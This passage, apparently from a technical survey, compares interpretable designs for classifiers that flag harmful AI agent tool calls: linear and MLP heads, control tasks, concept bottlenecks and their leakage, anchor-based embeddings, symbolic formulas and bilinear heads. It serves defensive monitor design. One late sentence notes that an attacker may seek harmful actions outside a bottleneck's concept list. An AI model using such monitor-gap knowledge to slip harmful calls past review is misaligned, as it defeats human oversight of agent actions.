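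Even a map restricted to linear functions may learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the concept is linear. Otherwise, researchers have to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed rule for doing so.

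## Classifiers built to show their deciding features

A developer who hasn't trained the head yet can avoid some of this testing by choosing a more readable design. One option is a linear head, which applies the same weights to every embedding. Other designs put named quantities between the embedding and the label, or replace the MLP with a mathematically simpler function. Most of these designs lose some accuracy or need extra labelling, and a named quantity may not measure what its name suggests.

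### Whether the task needs an MLP

On some tasks, an MLP is no more accurate than logistic regression. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained three kinds of head on the internal states of three language models: logistic regression, an MLP with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units, and an MLP with three such layers. The heads classified film reviews as positive or negative, or text messages as spam or ordinary. The table gives accuracy averaged over four layers of each language model.

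| Task and where the state comes from | Language model | Logistic regression | One hidden layer | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, end of the text | Gemma-3-4B | 85.5% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 86.2% | 85.9% | 85.7% |
| Spam, end of the text | Gemma-3-4B | 97.7% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 98.1% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 97.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
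| Spam, after the model writes 20 tokens | Gemma-3-4B | 91.0% | 96.7% | 96.1% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 91.1% | 97.1% | 96.5% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 97.1% | 96.7% |

On reviews, the linear head did as well as the MLPs or slightly better. On spam, the MLP with one hidden layer made between a third and a half as many errors as the linear head at the end of the text, and 20 tokens later its lead had grown to about six percentage points. Adding two more hidden layers hardly helped. Khatri didn't measure how much accuracy varies with the training seed, so the smallest differences may be noise.

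These were internal states, and sentence embeddings may behave differently. The earlier comparison of probes for hidden malicious instructions favoured linear probes, so which head works better seems to depend on the task. A developer therefore has to try both, and needs about 900 test calls per head to reliably distinguish an accuracy of 97.7% from one of 99.3%, or fewer if both heads label the same calls. Agent Action Guard's test set probably had 31 calls.

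### Control tasks

A flexible head can score well by memorising details that have nothing to do with the property of interest. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this for probes that predict grammatical properties of words. In a control task, each distinct word gets a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a verb. Grammar can't predict these labels, but a probe can memorise them word by word and then do well on new sentences. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure:

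$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Every kind of probe that Hewitt and Liang tested had more capacity than it needed at ordinary settings. Shrinking an MLP's hidden layer to ten units caused little loss of accuracy. Linear and bilinear probes were the most selective, but MLPs were the most accurate at finding which words depend on each other grammatically, so the simpler probes could not extract some of the information about sentence structure.

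*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a selectivity of 40.81 points for logistic regression and 24.43 for an MLP on a part-of-speech task. It also questions this measure, because high accuracy on the control task may reflect the representation as well as the probe's ability to memorise. The control task gives each word a fixed random label, and the representation usually contains enough information to identify the word.

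A developer could test an action classifier by assigning each tool a random label, training the head to predict it, and scoring the head on new calls to the same tools. A high score would mean that the head can treat each tool as a special case, a shortcut it might also take with the real labels. A linear head could do this too. If the 123 embeddings in Agent Action Guard are linearly independent, a linear head with 384 weights can fit any labels on them perfectly.

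### Scoring named concepts first

A concept bottleneck scores a list of named concepts and then computes the label from those scores alone. If $x$ is the embedding, the concept scores $c$ and the logits $z$ are

$$c = W_C\,x, \qquad z = W_A\,c + b$$

Let $a_{kj}$ be the weight in $W_A$ that connects concept $j$ to label $k$. The concept then contributes $(a_{\text{harmful},j} - a_{\text{safe},j})\,c_j$ to the margin of "harmful" over "safe". With invented numbers, the explanation for the threatening message might look like this:

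| Concept | Score | Weight in the margin | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens a person | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Deletes data | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Sends a message | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the constant is −1, the margin is 2.1. A reviewer can follow this without knowing anything about embeddings, and would notice a problem if "sends a message" had the largest weight.

The original design needs a label for every concept in every training example, which means 2,460 labels for 123 actions and 20 concepts. Newer systems use other models to supply these labels, and several of them classify human actions in video. *PCBEAR* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates the positions of people's joints in each frame, clusters short sequences of poses and uses each cluster as a concept. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea in a system called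 DANCE. GPT-4o lists the objects and places that usually go with each action, and a model that embeds both video and text scores every training video for those objects and places.

The table compares each system with a model that has the same encoder but no concepts. KTH-5 and HAA-49 are reduced versions of larger datasets.

| System and dataset | Without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DANCE, KTH | 89.7% | 91.1% |
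| DANCE, Penn Action | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| DANCE, HAA-100 | 73.5% | 70.7% |
| DANCE, UCF-101 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| PCBEAR, KTH-5, 257 concepts | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| PCBEAR, Penn Action, 328 concepts | 95.3% | 97.9% |
| PCBEAR, HAA-49, 300 concepts | 79.6% | 78.7% |
| PCBEAR, HAA-49, 2,145 concepts | 79.6% | 83.9% |

Using the concepts lowered accuracy by at most 2.8 points here, and sometimes raised it. A concept layer can't add information that the embedding lacks, so the gains probably come from differences in training.

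*Concepts in Motion* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) describes MoTIF, which divides a video into short windows and scores each window for every concept. The score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the window and the concept's name. MoTIF then processes each concept's scores over time separately, so each contribution to the prediction belongs to one concept.

Letting the concepts mix raised accuracy by up to 10.1 points on Something-Something V2, a dataset with labels such as "putting something onto something". MoTIF reached 41.9% in the main comparison and 44.8% with an encoder fine-tuned for the dataset. VideoMAE V2, an unrestricted model, reached 76.8%, but the two models also differ in their encoders and training, so the concepts account for only part of the gap.

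People tend to like these explanations. In a user study of DANCE, participants preferred its explanations to those of each of three alternatives in more than 70% of responses. They also rated how well concepts matched the motion in sample videos, on a scale from 1 to 5. The pose sequences averaged 4.3, concepts defined by experts 3.4 and descriptions written by GPT-4o 2.3. In a study of MoTIF, eight raters preferred explanations that covered both the whole video and a particular window in 55.6% of 72 ratings, and explanations of the whole video alone in 23.6%. Both studies measured what people found helpful or fitting, not whether the explanations helped anyone predict what the model would do.

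A developer can also repair a concept bottleneck by hand. DANCE gave a relevant motion concept zero weight when classifying volleyball spikes. Lee and colleagues changed that weight to 1 without retraining the model. On videos with altered backgrounds, this corrected 98 errors and introduced one.

### Leakage

Concept scores can carry information about things other than the concepts they are named for, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a bottleneck's only concept is "deletes data". A threatening message and a weather request both delete nothing, so both should score 0. But if the threat scores 0.08 and the weather request 0.02, a final layer that computes a margin of $100c - 5$ gives them margins of 3 and −3. Both labels are correct, but the explanation for the threat's label is that "deletes data" contributed 8 points, when the classifier has detected hostility from a small error in the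 deletion score.

With many concepts, leakage can be complete. Substituting the first equation of the bottleneck into the second gives

$$z = W_A W_C\,x + b$$

A bottleneck of this form is therefore a linear classifier of the embedding. If the concept directions span the embedding space, which requires at least as many concepts as coordinates, the scores determine the embedding exactly. The final layer can then reproduce any linear classifier of the embedding, whatever the concepts are called. PCBEAR uses 2,145 concepts for HAA-49, and its encoder has 768 coordinates, so its higher accuracy with more concepts isn't evidence that pose concepts are sufficient for the task. Both systems penalise large weights in the final layer to keep most of them at zero, which reduces leakage but doesn't prevent it.

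Several tests can detect leakage:

- Round every concept score to 0 or 1 and retrain the final layer. In the example above, the threat and the weather request would both become 0, and the classifier could no longer separate them.
- Replace the scores with concept labels from people. If accuracy falls, the final layer was probably using something besides the concepts, although it may also be reacting to exact zeros and ones that it never saw in training.
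- Replace the concept directions with random ones and retrain the final layer. If accuracy stays the same, the named concepts aren't what makes the classifier accurate.
- Train a second classifier to predict an unrelated property, such as the tool's name, from the scores. Success beyond what the true concept values allow means that the scores contain more than their names suggest.

When Knab and colleagues set each video's four most influential concepts to zero, MoTIF's label stayed the same for only 2.8% of videos on one dataset and 14.2% on another. Setting four random concepts to zero left more than 90% of labels unchanged. The labels therefore depend on the concept scores, but setting a score to zero removes both its named meaning and its leaked information, so this test can't separate their effects.

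Rounding the scores also exposes gaps in the list of concepts. If the list omits "reveals a password", a classifier with rounded scores can't detect that kind of harm, though leakage through unrounded scores might have let it do so.

### Embeddings whose numbers have meanings

Another approach gives every number in the embedding a meaning before any classifier uses it. The oldest example is a count of each word in the text. Newer methods generate about 10,000 yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the sentence include a specific location?", and have a language model or a smaller trained model answer them for each text. The answers, written as ones and zeros, form the embedding.

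*LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) uses similarity to sample texts instead. It embeds a large collection of sentences with an ordinary encoder and chooses 200 to 500 that are far apart, which it calls anchors. Each number in a new text's embedding is its cosine similarity to one anchor. The table compares these embeddings on three kinds of task, where higher scores are better. AngIE is the ordinary encoder used in this version of LDIR.

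| Embedding | Numbers per text | Sentence similarity | Document retrieval | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AngIE | 1,024 | 85.9 | 56.2 | 42.1 |
| LDIR with AngIE | 500 | 82.8 | 46.7 | 38.7 |
| Questions, newer method (CQG-MBQA) | 9,614 | 77.6 | 30.0 | 35.5 |
| Questions, older method (QAEmb-MBQA) | 10,654 | 65.2 | 17.2 | 29.0 |
| Word counts | 28,996 | 56.2 | 24.0 | 10.6 |

The losses are small for sentence similarity and large for retrieval. None of the tasks involves training a classifier, so the loss for an action classifier might be larger or smaller.

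LDIR is easier to compute than the answers to 10,000 questions, but its numbers are harder to interpret. In one of the paper's examples, the title of an article about recognising names in text has a similarity of 0.76 to an anchor on the same subject, 0.53 to one about detecting emotions in tutoring conversations, and still 0.38 and 0.36 to two about antennas. A reader can therefore learn little from a score of 0.38, and can't tell from a high score whether two texts share a topic, a tone or a sentence structure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that similarity is less explicit than an answer to a question.

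When all embeddings have length 1, LDIR's numbers are a linear function of the original embedding, like the scores in a concept bottleneck. Similarities to different anchors overlap heavily, so a linear head may use one anchor to cancel what it shares with another. An anchor about antennas could then get a large weight in a classifier of harmful messages.

### Formulas over coordinates

Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues (2025), in *From Embeddings to Equations*, replaced the head with formulas that add, subtract, multiply and divide embedding coordinates. They found these by genetic programming, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate formulas and keeps those that fit best. The search fitted the formulas to the true labels, so they are separate classifiers, although the paper calls them surrogates. In this they differ from the decision trees that imitate game-playing programs.

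The table gives F1 scores both averaged over 30 runs and for the set of formulas that Khorshidi and colleagues selected to balance accuracy and size. The length counts every operation, coordinate and constant.

| Task | Average F1 | F1 of selected formulas | Coordinates used | Median formula length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 0.950 | 0.979 | 31 of 768 | 70 |
| Newsgroup topic | 0.776 | 0.810 | 113 of 768 | 109 |
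| Handwritten digits | 0.982 | 0.991 | 17 of 1,024 | 15 |
| Photographs in ten classes | 0.973 | 0.991 | 76 of 1,024 | 164 |
| Matching captions to images | 0.973 | 0.991 | 34 of 1,152 | 270 |

The paper doesn't compare its classifier with a linear or MLP head trained on the same embeddings, so we don't know how much accuracy it loses. Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. The caption test has equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, so the reported F1 of 0.991 implies an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.98, but the paper reports 0.933. Two of the printed newsgroup formulas use coordinates 778 and 831 of an embedding that has only 768 coordinates.

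The digit formulas are short enough to examine. In standard notation, the first one is

$$z_1 = d_{618} + d_{303} - \frac{d_{12}\,d_{901}}{d_{618} + d_{303} - 1.73}$$

Here $d_{618}$ is the value of coordinate 618. Anyone with the embedding can compute this logit by hand, but the formula doesn't show what in the image makes $d_{618}$ large. Khorshidi and colleagues note that tracing the coordinates back to words or image regions needs further attribution. An equally good encoder with rotated axes would also need a different formula.

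A coordinate can seem more important than it is. All ten digit formulas start with $d_{618}$ as a separate term, which cancels in the softmax and doesn't affect any prediction. Coordinate 618 still affects predictions through the fractions, but it probably ranks first in the paper's importance ranking partly because of the term that cancels. Comparing the logits of two labels would avoid this mistake.

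### Products in place of ReLU

A bilinear head remains nonlinear but has no activation regions. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the embedding and multiplies them, instead of applying ReLU to one. If unit $j$ has the weight vectors $w_j$ and $v_j$ and a weight of $p_j$ in the margin, then without constants

$$m(x) = \sum_j p_j\,(w_j \cdot x)(v_j \cdot x) = x^\top Q\,x, \qquad Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j p_j\,\big(w_j v_j^\top + v_j w_j^\top\big)$$

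The matrix $Q$ is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$ of length 1 with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Writing the margin in terms of them gives

$$m(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i \cdot x)^2$$

Each eigenvector contributes its eigenvalue times the square of the embedding's component along it. These contributions add up exactly to the margin, and the same formula holds for every embedding. By contrast, the eigenvectors of a ReLU head's average gradient outer product only summarise the head's sensitivity over a dataset.

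A single bilinear unit can handle the earlier example that defeats every linear head, in which calls that delete data lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and other calls lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The margin $m = 2x_1x_2$ separates them, and it equals

$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

Movement in either direction along (1, 1) is evidence of deletion, and movement along (1, −1) is evidence against it. This form always gives $x$ and $-x$ the same margin. Adding constants to the weighted sums removes this limitation, and the same mathematics still applies if we append a coordinate fixed at 1 to the embedding.

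In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) tested the method on image classifiers. For handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors looked like strokes or whole digits, and the top ones from separate training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. In models trained without added noise, some eigenvectors gave large weights to pixels at the edge of the image, which revealed overfitting. In the earlier *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten eigenvectors per digit in a model with 300 dimensions, and accuracy fell by less than 1%.

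Pearce and colleagues also tried a task with a known answer. A classifier had learned to label images by their similarity to one picture of a 1 or to its negative. In a bilinear version, they recovered that picture from the weights alone, as the leading eigenvector. Their language models with bilinear layers predicted text as well as standard models after the same training time, and slightly worse after the same amount of data.

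Eigenvectors would be harder to interpret for sentence embeddings, because they can't be viewed as pictures. A developer would have to name each one by reading the calls with large components along it. Because the component is squared, calls at opposite ends of an eigenvector affect the margin in the same way, so threats could lie at one end and file deletions at the other. Pearce and colleagues warn that an eigenvector may not stand for a single idea, especially when many eigenvalues are large.

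### What a reviewer would see

The designs differ most in what they would show the reviewer of a blocked message.

| Design | Accuracy in the tests above | Extra labelling | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | Level with an MLP on reviews, 1 to 6 points lower on spam | None | Weights on unnamed coordinates |
| Concept bottleneck | From 2.8 points lower to 4.3 higher on video | Concept labels from people or another model | "Threatens a person" added 2.7 |
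| Yes-or-no questions | Well below ordinary embeddings, not tested on classification | Thousands of answers per text, from a model | Questions and answers |
| Similarity to anchors | 3 points lower on similarity, 10 on retrieval | None | Sample texts that resemble the message |
| Formulas | No matched comparison | None | Arithmetic on unnamed coordinates |
| Bilinear head | Slightly below standard designs in language models, not tested on sentence embeddings | Names for the main eigenvectors | A few directions with exact contributions |

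Only the concept bottleneck and the question embeddings give a reviewer something close to a reason for the label, and both depend on another model or a person to judge the concepts correctly. Neither makes the encoder easier to interpret. A score of 0.9 for "threatens a person" can be wrong, and explaining that score raises the same problems as explaining the original label.

These limits matter when an MLP is more accurate. At the rates for Gemma and Qwen on spam, a linear head would mislabel about 230 of 10,000 messages and an MLP about 70. A developer who chose the linear head would get simpler explanations but about 160 more errors, some of which could be harmful calls the classifier let through. With a concept bottleneck, an attacker may also look for harmful actions that its list of concepts doesn't cover.

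A developer who keeps the MLP can still look for explanations by computing its local weights, ablating directions or changing one property of the text at a time. The developer could also train a concept bottleneck to copy the MLP's labels and show reviewers the bottleneck's explanation whenever the two models agree. The MLP's label might still depend on other features, so the explanation would be a hypothesis to test with edited texts.
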